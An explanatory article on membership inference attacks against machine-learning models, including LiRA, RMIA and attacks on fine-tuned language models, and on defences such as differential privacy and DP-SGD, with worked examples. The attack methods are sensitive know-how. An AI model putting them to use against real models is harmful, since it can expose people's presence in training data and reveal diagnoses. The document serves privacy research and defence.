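# Defences against membership inference: differential privacy, relaxed loss and purification, and what they cost in accuracy

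## What membership inference is and why models leak it

A membership inference attack is an attempt to tell whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members. The attacker usually has the record already and wants to learn only whether it is a member. Researchers first studied the problem on medical and genetic datasets, and *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) extended it to machine learning.

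Knowing that someone's record was in the training data can reveal something sensitive about them. For example, a model might predict from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work for a cancer patient. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so anyone who can show that a person's blood results were in that data has learned the person's diagnosis. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, and add that membership may be harmless when the training data come from the general population. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) write in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that membership is not very sensitive in itself in most settings, and that auditors test for it because it is an easily measured proxy for worse leaks.

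In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) doubt that the threat is real. They accept that membership in some datasets, such as the records of an addiction programme, is sensitive. But they argue that unless the training data cover a whole population, the attacker can't be sure that a match is the right person, because someone else may share the details the attacker knows. This objection weakens as the attacker knows more, since two people are unlikely to share, for example, a full chest X-ray or blood panel.

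Membership privacy is also narrower than privacy in general. A model that links a visible trait to a genetic disease reveals the disease risk of everyone with the trait, including people whose data was not used to train it. Shokri and colleagues exclude this kind of disclosure because no useful model could avoid it. They consider only what a model reveals about people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

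### The attack as a game

Researchers define the attack precisely as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) sets out the following version.

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set; on tails, a fresh record from the same population.
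3. The attacker receives the record, its correct label and access to the model, and guesses how the coin fell.

Records used in training and records left out come from the same population, so the attacker needs the model to guess correctly more than 50% of the time. Knolle and colleagues use a variant that fixes the record and asks the attacker to distinguish between two models whose training data differ only in whether they include it. This variant measures the risk to a single person, while the original game averages over everyone.

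Attackers differ in how much access they have to the model. A black-box attacker can only send it inputs and read its outputs, while a white-box attacker also has its parameters, the numbers set by training, and can inspect every step of its computation. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, the best possible attack depends only on the model's loss on the record, a measure of its error. Under those assumptions, having the parameters gives the attacker no advantage over querying the model.

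Suri and colleagues dispute the proof's assumption that the chance of training ending at a given set of parameters depends only on the training loss. They derive that, because ordinary training moves in discrete steps, its end point also depends on the slope and curvature of the loss around it, which a black-box attacker can't see. The attack they built on this beat the leading black-box attacks, though only in simple settings. Most researchers still assume a black-box attacker, partly because they consider it more realistic. Knolle and colleagues point out that a careful hospital would not hand out its parameters, whereas anyone posing as a user can send a query.

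### Why training leaves a trace

A classifier takes in a record and returns a confidence vector, a list of probabilities with one entry for each possible label. The label with the highest probability is the model's prediction. To train it, the developer needs a number for how wrong the model is on a record, and that number is the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label:

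ℓ = −ln(p)

A model that gives the correct label a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.01 on that record. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 10% it is 2.30. Stochastic gradient descent trains the model on one small batch of records at a time. For each batch, it calculates how to change each parameter to lower the loss on those records, then adjusts the parameters slightly in that direction. Training usually goes through the whole dataset many times.

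Each of those nudges lowers the loss on members, but it lowers the loss on other records only as far as they resemble the members. Learning a general pattern lowers the loss on members and non-members alike, whereas fitting the noise or oddities of particular training records lowers it only on those records. Overfitting is too much of this fitting to particular records. The generalisation gap, which is the difference between the model's performance on its training data and on new data, measures it.

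Membership leakage can grow during training along with the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and plotted its confidence on members and non-members as training progressed. The two distributions drifted apart, and by the end the model classified 99.97% of its training images correctly and 87.91% of new ones.

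Shokri and colleagues saw the same relationship across tasks. They used Google's prediction service to train models on shoppers' purchase records, divided into 2 to 100 classes. With 2 classes, the model was right on 98.4% of new records, and about half of the attacker's "member" guesses were correct, no better than chance. With 100 classes, accuracy on new records dropped to 65.9% while training accuracy stayed near 100%, and 93.5% of the "member" guesses were correct.

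Yeom and colleagues turned the relationship into a theorem. They score an attacker by advantage, the share of members the attacker correctly flags minus the share of non-members the attacker wrongly flags. An advantage of 0 is guessing and 1 is perfection. Suppose that the loss can never exceed some number B. The attacker queries the model once, computes the loss ℓ on the record, and answers "non-member" with probability ℓ/B. Averaged over new records, the chance of that answer is the mean loss on new data divided by B; averaged over members, it is the mean training loss divided by B. Subtracting one from the other gives

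advantage = (mean loss on new data − mean loss on training data) / B

which is the generalisation gap, measured in loss, divided by B.

In the simplest case, a wrong label counts as a loss of 1 and a right label as 0. B is then 1, and the attacker guesses "member" whenever the model gets the label right. Against Khalil and colleagues' image classifier, this rule would have an advantage of 12 percentage points, equal to the gap in accuracy, and would win the coin game 56% of the time. Other attacks can do better. Khalil and colleagues measured an advantage of 22 points on the same model with attacks that used more of the confidence vector than the label.

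The theorem doesn't strictly cover cross-entropy loss, which has no upper limit, but the idea carries over well enough in practice. Yeom and colleagues tested an attacker who makes one query and guesses "member" if the loss is below the model's average training loss. On CIFAR-10, 69% of the "member" guesses were right, and on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, 87% were. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that models learn with almost no gap between training and test performance, the figure was 50.5%.

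A large gap is therefore enough for a leak, but not necessary. Yeom and colleagues showed this with a rigged training procedure, which plants extra records that only an accomplice with a secret key knows how to query. The resulting image models leaked nearly all their members and lost 1.4 to 4.7 points of accuracy. The size of the gap made no visible difference to the leak.

Models trained normally can also leak membership when the gap between their training and test accuracy is small. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, attacked CIFAR-10 models that were 90% accurate on new images and models that were 65% accurate on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. When the attack could wrongly label almost no non-members as members, the CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack despite their smaller gap. Khalil and colleagues found that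 the members still exposed in models that generalise well are often outliers, such as noisy or hard-to-classify pictures that look unlike the rest of their class. A model can hardly get such a record right without memorising it. Theoretical work suggests that the best accuracy on new data requires some memorising of rare cases. If that is right, a defence that prevents this memorising will reduce accuracy somewhat, however well it is designed.

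### How to measure an attack

Most attacks give each record a score, where a higher score suggests membership, and flag every record above some threshold. At a given threshold, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. Attack accuracy is the share of all guesses that are right when members and non-members are equally numerous. The area under the curve of TPR against FPR (AUC) does not depend on a particular threshold. It is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5.

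Accuracy and AUC are averages, so they can hide what matters most to the people in the data. Two hypothetical attacks on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members illustrate this. The diffuse attack produces normally distributed scores that average a twentieth of a standard deviation higher for members. The targeted attack ranks 200 unusual members above everybody else but cannot distinguish the remaining 9,800 from non-members.

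| Attack and threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse, lenient | 5,100 | 4,900 | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| Diffuse, strict | 12 | 10 | 0.12% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Targeted, lenient | 5,100 | 5,000 | 51% | 50% | 50.5% |
| Targeted, strict | 210 | 10 | 2.1% | 0.1% | 51% |

Both attacks reach a best accuracy of 51%, and both have an AUC of 0.51. Yet the diffuse attacker can't point to anyone with confidence: even at the strict threshold, 10 of the 22 people flagged are innocent. The targeted attacker flags 220 people and is right about 210 of them, and by raising the threshold a little further can name the 200 with no mistakes at all. (In a real population, where members may be rare, a positive guess is worth less than these balanced counts suggest.)

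Carlini and colleagues made this argument with a similar pair of attacks, and proposed reporting TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1%. When they tested the simple loss threshold against a CIFAR-10 model, it was 60% accurate but identified no members at an FPR of 0.1%. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, because many images are so easy that the model has a tiny loss on them whether or not it trained on them. High loss was far more informative, as the 1% of images with the highest loss were all non-members. Members do have lower loss on average, but to judge a single record, the attacker needs to know what loss to expect if the model had not trained on it. Attackers estimate this from reference models, which they train or borrow for comparison.

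Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on random halves of the patients in each of seven clinical datasets. For each patient, they compared the confidence of models trained on that person's data with the confidence of models that weren't. In aggregate the attacks looked close to guessing, but for a small group of patients they were nearly perfect. This group was bigger for larger models. On a set of skin photographs, the share of images with an individual AUC of 0.95 or more rose from none with a small network to one in ten with a much larger one. These results assume that the attacker has good reference models and, in most of the tests, the patient's complete record. When Knolle and colleagues removed most of an emergency-room record and left such things as age, sex, complaint and vital signs, the attacks generally got weaker, but some patients remained exposed.

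### Where a defence can act, and what it costs

A defender can act during training, at the query or at the output. Changing the training data, the loss or the update rule leaves less trace of the training records in the model itself, so the protection still holds if an attacker obtains the parameters. Training defences include differential privacy, which provably limits how much any one record can affect the result, and methods that stop the loss on members from falling too far. A query defence alters the incoming record before the model processes it, and an output defence rounds, distorts or withholds the confidence vector. Neither changes the model, so neither protects against an attacker who has a copy and can run it directly.

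Hiding the output also has limited effect because an attacker who knows the correct label can still check whether the model got it right. Shokri and colleagues' attack on a purchase classifier was 92% accurate. Rounding the probabilities to one decimal place reduced that to 89%, and returning only the predicted label reduced it to 66%, still well above chance. Yeom and colleagues' theorem gives almost the same figure, 67%, for a model like this one, which was right on all its training records and 66% of new ones. Only a smaller generalisation gap would have lowered that figure.

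Defences can reduce a model's utility and increase the computation it needs. Utility usually means accuracy on new data, but a defence can make a model less useful without changing its accuracy. For example, a doctor who sees only "pneumonia" instead of "78% chance of pneumonia" has less information to work with. The extra computation happens during training or each time someone uses the model, depending on the defence. Khalil and colleagues measured both effects for differentially private training on purchase data. The attack's AUC fell from 0.57 to 0.50, which is equivalent to guessing, while accuracy on new records fell from 87.5% to 61.2% and training time rose from 1,201 to 3,507 seconds.

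## How score-based and reference-based attacks work

A score-based attack computes a number from the output of the model under attack (the target model) on a record, and compares it with a threshold that is the same for every record. A reference-based attack compares that number with those computed from other models' outputs on the same record. A defence can stop a score-based attack that uses the best threshold and still leave some people exposed to a reference-based attack, so testing with only one kind of attack can be misleading.

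### One threshold for every record

The simplest score is whether the model predicts the correct label. The model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the correct label, is more informative. The loss depends only on this probability and falls as it rises, so a threshold on loss is equivalent to one on confidence. The attacker can choose the threshold by training a similar model on their own data, where they know which records are members, and finding the value that best separates members from non-members.

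An attacker who doesn't know the correct label can use entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the labels:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ)

Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one label, as it often is for members. But it is equally low when the model is confidently wrong, which suggests a non-member. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, fixed this with a modified entropy that takes the correct label y into account:

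M = −(1 − p_y) ln(p_y) − Σ pᵢ ln(1 − pᵢ), where the sum runs over the wrong labels

Suppose a model with three labels returns probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%. The ordinary entropy is 0.11 whichever label is correct. The modified entropy is 0.0006 if the first label is correct and 8.4 if it isn't, so only the correct prediction looks like a prediction for a member.

Song and Mittal also set a separate threshold for each class, because some classes are harder to learn than others. They then used their attacks to re-test two published defences. The defences' designers had tested them only against neural networks trained to recognise members, and reported attack accuracies close to 50%. The simple threshold attacks were 58.6% to 74.2% accurate on the same defended models. A neural network attacker has settings to tune, and tuning them badly makes a defence look stronger than it is.

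### Why the threshold should vary by record

Sablayrolles and colleagues worked out what the best possible attack would be if training behaved in a particular, idealised way. They assumed that training is random and ends at a given set of parameters θ with probability proportional to

exp(−total training loss / T)

where the temperature T sets how random the outcome is. At a low temperature, training almost always ends at parameters with a very low loss.

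The attacker sees θ and wants to know how much more likely it would be if the record z had been in the training data. Adding z to the data multiplies the expression above by exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T), where ℓ(θ, z) is the model's loss on z. To keep the probabilities summing to 1, the attacker must then divide by the average of the same factor over models trained without z. Taking logarithms gives

ln(likelihood ratio) = (τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z)) / T

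where τ(z) is roughly the loss that models typically have on z when they have not trained on it. (More exactly, it is an average of those losses that gives the low ones more weight.) The attacker doesn't know the other training records either, so the optimal attack averages the resulting probability of membership over the possibilities.

The parameters θ enter the formula only through ℓ(θ, z), so the attacker needs only the loss if the assumption about training holds, which Suri and colleagues dispute. The threshold τ(z) is more useful for defences because it varies by record, so a low loss is evidence of membership only if other models have a high loss on the same record. Raising T shrinks the ratio towards the point where it gives no information, which hints at why adding randomness to training protects the training data.

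In Sablayrolles and colleagues' experiments, varying the threshold by record barely improved accuracy. They attacked a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, estimating each record's threshold from 30 reference models, and were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 77.1% for a single threshold on the loss. They therefore used the single threshold in their larger experiments. But accuracy did not reflect the varying threshold's advantage at low false-positive rates. When Carlini and colleagues re-ran the two kinds of attack on a better-trained CIFAR-10 model, the varying threshold was less accurate than the single one, yet it found some members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where the single threshold found none.

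### LiRA: two curves for each record

Carlini and colleagues introduced the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) in the same work. It estimates how the target model would probably score a record if it had trained on that record and if it had not, then checks which estimate better fits the model's actual score.

1. The attacker trains many reference models, half with the record in their training data and half without it. If each model gets a random half of a large pool of records, the same set of models serves for every record in the pool.
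2. The attacker reads off each model's confidence p in the record's correct label and converts it to ln(p/(1 − p)). Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas the converted scores roughly follow a normal curve. A confidence of 90% becomes 2.2, 99% becomes 4.6 and 99.9% becomes 6.9.
3. The attacker fits one normal curve to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the scores from models trained without it. This takes only four numbers, two means and two standard deviations.
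4. The attacker queries the target model, converts its confidence in the same way, and divides the height of the "with" curve at that score by the height of the "without" curve. A high ratio points to membership.

LiRA thresholds the likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-positive rate finds more true positives. LiRA only approximates this optimal test, because it reduces the whole model to one score and assumes that score is normally distributed.

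Two invented records show what the reference models add. Let all the curves have a standard deviation of 1.

| | Hard record | Easy record |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score without training on it | −1 | 5 |
| Mean score with training on it | 3 | 5.5 |
| Target model's score | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Target model's confidence | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| Target model's loss | 0.079 | 0.004 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 403 | about 1.13 |

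A global loss threshold ranks these records in the wrong order. The easy record has by far the lower loss, so any threshold that flags the hard record also flags the easy one. But models give the easy record a tiny loss whether or not they trained on it, so its low loss is almost no evidence of membership. The hard record's loss of 2.5 is stronger evidence, because a model that had not trained on that record would very rarely give it a loss that low.

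When both curves have the same standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the ratio simplifies to

(mean with − mean without) × (score − midpoint of the two means) / σ²

For the hard record this is 4 × 1.5 = 6, and e⁶ is about 403. For the easy record it is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and e^0.125 is about 1.13. The second factor is a threshold that varies by record, similar to the one in Sablayrolles and colleagues' attack. The first factor gives more weight to records that change the model a lot, which are the ones an attacker can identify with confidence.

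If the attacker starts with a 50% probability that each record is a member, a ratio of 403 raises that probability to 99.8% for the hard record. The easy record's probability rises only to 53%, which is too little to identify it as a member. If only one candidate in a thousand is a member, the same ratio of 403 gives the hard record a probability of 29%.

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks, using 256 reference models for the attacks that needed them. Some of their results were:

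| Attack | Threshold | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Same for all records | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| Modified entropy (Song and Mittal) | Varies by class | 0.1% | 1.4% | 59.5% |
| Loss (Sablayrolles and colleagues) | Varies by record | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.3% |
| LiRA | Two curves per record | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% |

LiRA is only modestly more accurate than a loss threshold, which takes almost no compute to run. But at a low false-positive rate, LiRA finds members that the loss threshold can't. Varying the threshold by class barely helps at that rate, presumably because records within a class differ so much. These results are for a well-equipped attacker who can copy the target's training procedure, and LiRA does worse under more realistic conditions.

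### Attacking without training on the record

The version of LiRA described above is an online attack, which requires the attacker to train models on the record in question and to train again for each new record. An offline attack uses only models trained in advance without the record, so it has no "with" curve. Offline LiRA measures how unlikely a score as high as the target's would be for a non-member. In the example, the hard record scores 3.5 standard deviations above its "without" mean, which would happen about once in 4,300 times for a non-member. The easy record scores half a standard deviation above its mean, which would happen 31% of the time.

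Studies disagree on how much the attacker loses by working offline. Carlini and colleagues found that, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the offline attack's true-positive rate was at most 20% lower than their best online attack's with the same number of reference models. In *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023), Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri ran the published code and got much weaker results. On CIFAR-10, offline LiRA had an AUC of 0.55 with 127 reference models, while online LiRA reached 0.72 with 254. They note that other researchers had also failed to match the original offline figures.

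Their own attack, the Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA), needs fewer reference models because it also uses a large set of other records from the same population. For the record x, the attacker divides the target model's confidence by the average confidence of the reference models:

a(x) = target's confidence in x / average reference confidence in x

The attacker calculates the same quantity for each population record z. The membership score is the share of population records for which a(x)/a(z) is at least γ, a number the attacker sets at 1 or slightly above. RMIA therefore measures whether the target's confidence has risen unusually far for x compared with other records. Without that comparison, an attacker could mistake a target that is generally more confident than the reference models for one trained on x.

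In the LiRA example, the target's confidence on the hard record is about three times the average of models trained without it, a rise that few non-members would match. Its confidence on the easy record is only about 1% above the average for that record, so many non-members would show a larger rise. The score also makes the error rate easy to control. With γ at 1, an attacker who flags only records whose rise exceeds that of 99% of the population should wrongly flag about 1% of non-members.

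RMIA's online version trains half of its reference models on x. The offline version uses only models trained without x and scales up their average confidence to estimate what models trained on x would have contributed.

RMIA's advantage over LiRA is clearest when the attacker has little computing power. With a single reference model on CIFAR-10, offline RMIA had an AUC of 0.69 and offline LiRA had 0.53, which was worse than the 0.58 from a plain loss threshold with no reference model. With 254 reference models and both attacks online, the AUCs were almost identical at 0.72. RMIA still identified more members with no false positives (3.2% against 2.0%), but LiRA had a slightly higher AUC on CIFAR-100.

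The ranking of the two attacks can change with the records as well as the budget. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) tested both on 24 especially vulnerable records, and LiRA had an AUC of 0.80 against RMIA's 0.68. Adding copies of the records to the training data lowered RMIA's AUC to 0.50, and adding close variants lowered it to 0.48, so it did no better than guessing. Both attacks rely on the difference that one exact record makes to the model, and that difference is small when the training data also contains a near-duplicate.

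### Reference models that imitate the target

The main obstacle to reference-based attacks is the computing time they need. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* that a single LiRA run on CIFAR-10 with the official code takes about six days on an A100, a powerful data-centre chip. Many researchers therefore run LiRA with 64 or 128 reference models instead of 256, which means they compare their new attacks with a weakened version of it.

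Du and colleagues argue that LiRA needs so many reference models because it trains them independently of the target model. They say the reference models differ from one another in ways that widen the score distributions for members and non-members, making them overlap. Their attack, IMIA, instead trains a small number of models to imitate the target.

1. The attacker trains a model to reproduce the target's confidence vectors on the attacker's own data. The training puts most weight on the correct label and the most tempting wrong one. Because the target probably never trained on these records, the imitation shows how it treats non-members.
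2. The attacker continues training the imitation on a chosen subset of those records with the ordinary loss. This version shows how the target might treat members.
3. To test a new record, the attacker gets its "without" scores from the first version of each imitation. For the "with" scores, the attacker substitutes those of similar records from the subset, and then checks which set the target's score is closer to.

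The attack works offline, since the attacker never trains on the record being tested. In experiments on six datasets, IMIA beat earlier attacks while using less than 5% of the computation required by the strongest ones. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, its true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.001% was more than nine times that of the best previous offline attack. The result matters for defenders who have assumed that only an attacker with a lot of computing power could threaten them. It also means that a later attack could find leakage in a defence that resisted LiRA, particularly if the defence was tested against a version of LiRA that uses little computation.

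### Attacks on language models

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a passage is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct next token, averaged over the passage. The simplest attack guesses that the model trained on a passage if the loss is below a threshold. This attack has the same weakness as it does with images, because a passage of stock phrases has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

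Min-K% is meant to reduce this problem by averaging over only the k% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, on the assumption that an unfamiliar passage will usually contain a few very unlikely words and a passage from the training data will contain fewer. A later version, Min-K%++, first adjusts each token's score for the spread of the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. Both are score-based attacks and need only the target model. A reference-based attacker instead compares the target's loss on the passage with another language model's loss on it, which corrects for how predictable the text is.

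Running LiRA in full means training many language models from scratch, which few researchers can afford. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 of them, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on a large collection of web text. They compared LiRA and RMIA on a model with 140 million parameters:

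| Reference models | LiRA, AUC | RMIA, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.594 | 0.643 |
| 64 | 0.678 | 0.658 |

RMIA did better than LiRA with between 4 and 16 reference models, although LiRA did almost as well by 16. LiRA did better with one or two reference models, and with more than 16. This partly contradicts Zarifzadeh and colleagues, who found that RMIA's advantage on images was largest with a single reference model. RMIA was also limited at very low false-positive rates because its score is a share of the population records, so with 10,000 records, scores can't differ by less than 1 in 10,000. Using more population records helped but took more computation, and LiRA still did better at those rates. However, RMIA did better when Hayes and colleagues ran both attacks offline on a smaller model.

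Neither attack reached an AUC of 0.7 on this model, however many reference models Hayes and colleagues used. LiRA also stayed below 0.7 on models of other sizes that were trained in the usual way, once on each passage of a dataset matched to the model's size. Training a model twice on half of the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. LiRA was right about 713 of the 1,000 passages it rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data.

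These results also weaken the case for treating membership inference as a proxy for worse leaks, such as the extraction of training text. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of those 713 passages and measured how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the most exposed passage, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attacker can therefore sometimes detect that a passage was in the training data without being able to extract it.

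Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller and often private dataset, leaves a clearer trace. If the original model is public, the attacker can also use it as the reference model. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model on 10,000 educational texts and measured how much this lowered the loss on each token. The average drop was 0.393 for members and 0.331 for non-members. The biggest drops didn't help an attacker tell the groups apart, because they came from specialist vocabulary that appeared in both and that the model had learned from the whole dataset.

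Chen and colleagues slide a short window along the text and count the windows in which the fine-tuned model has a lower loss than the reference model. Counting windows, rather than averaging over the whole text, keeps one technical term from dominating the result. Across eleven datasets, their attack had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best existing attack. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 14.6% of members instead of 5.2%.

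Another approach estimates how much the model still has to learn from a text. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) put similar material in the prompt and measured how much it improved the model's predictions of the text. Predictions improved very little for members, since the model had already trained on them. The attack needed no reference model. On a set of medical conversations, it had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.837 for Min-K%.

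Reference models for fine-tuned systems are also starting to take less computation to build. Developers often fine-tune only a small add-on, called an adapter, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference*, Nguyen, Cinà and colleagues (2026) fine-tune one adapter on the attacker's data and save its parameters at intervals during training. They fit a normal distribution to these snapshots and draw new adapters from it to use as reference models. Their attack needed only one fine-tuning run and outperformed standard reference-based attacks on models that answer questions about images, including business documents and medical scans.

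### Attacks that need only the label

A label-only attack uses the predicted label and ignores the probabilities. The simplest version checks whether the model classifies a record correctly, but it can't distinguish a member from a non-member that the model also classifies correctly. To tell them apart, the attacker can alter copies of the record, for example by adding noise to an image or shifting it a few pixels, and measure how much alteration it takes to change the label.

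This works because a model's predictions tend to be more stable for members. Preen and Smith (2026) note in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* that members withstand small, deliberately chosen changes better than other records do. Lowering the loss on a training record usually moves it further from the boundary where the model would switch labels. Suppose a model correctly classifies two photographs, and keeps the same label on 97 of 100 noisy copies of the first but only 70 of 100 copies of the second. The first is more likely to be a member. The attacker has recovered something like a confidence score from labels alone, but needs 100 queries per photograph instead of one.

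Label-only attacks are therefore an essential test of confidence masking, meaning defences that hide or distort the confidence vector but leave the predicted label unchanged. Such a defence can defeat every attack that uses the probabilities, including LiRA and RMIA. But because the labels stay the same, a label-only attack works just as well on the defended model as on the undefended one. To stop it, a defender has to change the labels, limit queries, or train the model so that its predictions are no more stable for members than for non-members.

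## What differential privacy guarantees and how DP-SGD delivers it

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. Researchers developed it for databases. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a table of hospital admissions, where a published average bill should barely depend on whether the table includes one patient's row. In machine learning, the result is the trained model.

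### The definition

The definition applies to training that is partly random, so that the same data can lead to different models. Two datasets are neighbours if one is a copy of the other with a single record added or removed. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

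Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small constant δ. e^ε is 1.11 when ε is 0.1, 2.72 when ε is 1, and 2,981 when ε is 8. If ε and δ were both 0, every dataset would give the same distribution of models, so a trained model would contain no information about its data.

The allowance δ has to be tiny because it can allow very bad outcomes. A procedure that published the whole dataset with probability δ, and otherwise ignored the data, would satisfy the definition with ε at 0. Ponomareva and colleagues call this a catastrophic failure. They note that the normally distributed noise in common use fails gracefully, meaning that a somewhat larger ε still holds. Developers usually set δ below 1/N, where N is the number of training records, and 10⁻⁵ is a common choice.

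### The limit on any attack

The limit on membership inference follows directly from the definition. For a given record, an attacker's rule divides all possible models into those that lead to the answer "member" and those that don't. Let S be the first group. If the record was in the training data, the probability that training produces a model in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, that probability is the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

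TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

A companion limit comes from swapping the two datasets and considering the models outside S, which lead to the answer "non-member". Without the record, the probability of such a model is 1 − FPR, and with the record it is 1 − TPR. Therefore

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ

The first limit matters most when the attacker makes few false accusations, and the second when the attacker misses few members. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, prove the converse, that a procedure is differentially private if it keeps every possible test within both limits for every pair of neighbours. Differential privacy is therefore equivalent to a limit on the best membership test in the worst case.

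Adding the two inequalities gives a limit on the attacker's advantage, TPR − FPR. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, derive it as

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

When there are equal numbers of members and non-members, an attack's accuracy is (1 + advantage)/2. If δ is negligible, accuracy is therefore at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that some attacks reach the advantage limit, so no tighter limit can be derived from ε and δ alone.

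| ε | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand can correctly flag fewer than three members in a thousand. At ε = 8, the first formula gives a limit above 100% and the second allows almost perfect detection. LiRA found 8.4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate on an undefended CIFAR-10 model. The formulas rule out that result only if ε is below about 4.4, the natural logarithm of 8.4%/0.1%. Yet Ponomareva and colleagues report that developers usually accept values of ε up to 10 for neural networks but choose values below 1 for simple database statistics.

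ε and δ also limit how much an attacker can learn about one person. When δ is negligible, the likelihood ratio for membership can't exceed e^ε. The hard record in the earlier LiRA example had a ratio of 403, enough to raise an attacker's suspicion of membership from 50% to 99.8%. At ε = 1, the ratio is at most 2.72, so a 50% suspicion can rise only to 73%, and a 0.1% suspicion only to 0.27%.

A guarantee that limited only the attacker's overall accuracy would protect people less. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) sets the noise so that no attacker's advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, can exceed 10 percentage points. That limit alone would allow an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% to identify up to 10.1% of members. A second calculation for the same noise shows that such an attacker could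 identify at most 0.92%.

### One step of DP-SGD

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). The standard version comes from Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. They limit each record's influence at every training step. They also considered training normally and adding noise to the finished parameters, but nobody has a useful, tight limit on how much one record can change those parameters, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model.

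DP-SGD needs the gradient for each record. This gradient has one number per parameter, which measures how quickly the loss on that record rises as the parameter increases.

1. The algorithm draws a random batch by including each of the N training records independently with probability q. The average batch size is L = qN.
2. It calculates a separate gradient g for each record in the batch. Ordinary training needs only their average.
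3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C, the clipping norm, by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). Long gradients shrink to length C, and the others stay as they are.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients. To each coordinate of the sum, it adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC, where the noise multiplier σ sets the strength of the protection.
5. It divides the noisy sum by L and moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction, which tends to lower the loss.

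Suppose a model has two parameters, C is 1, and the batch contains two records with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The first gradient has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so clipping divides it by 5 and gives (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5 and doesn't change. The sum is (0.9, 1.2). With σ at 1, the noise might be (−0.5, 0.7), which makes the sum (0.4, 1.9) and the average (0.2, 0.95). At a learning rate of 0.1, the first parameter falls by 0.02 and the second by 0.095.

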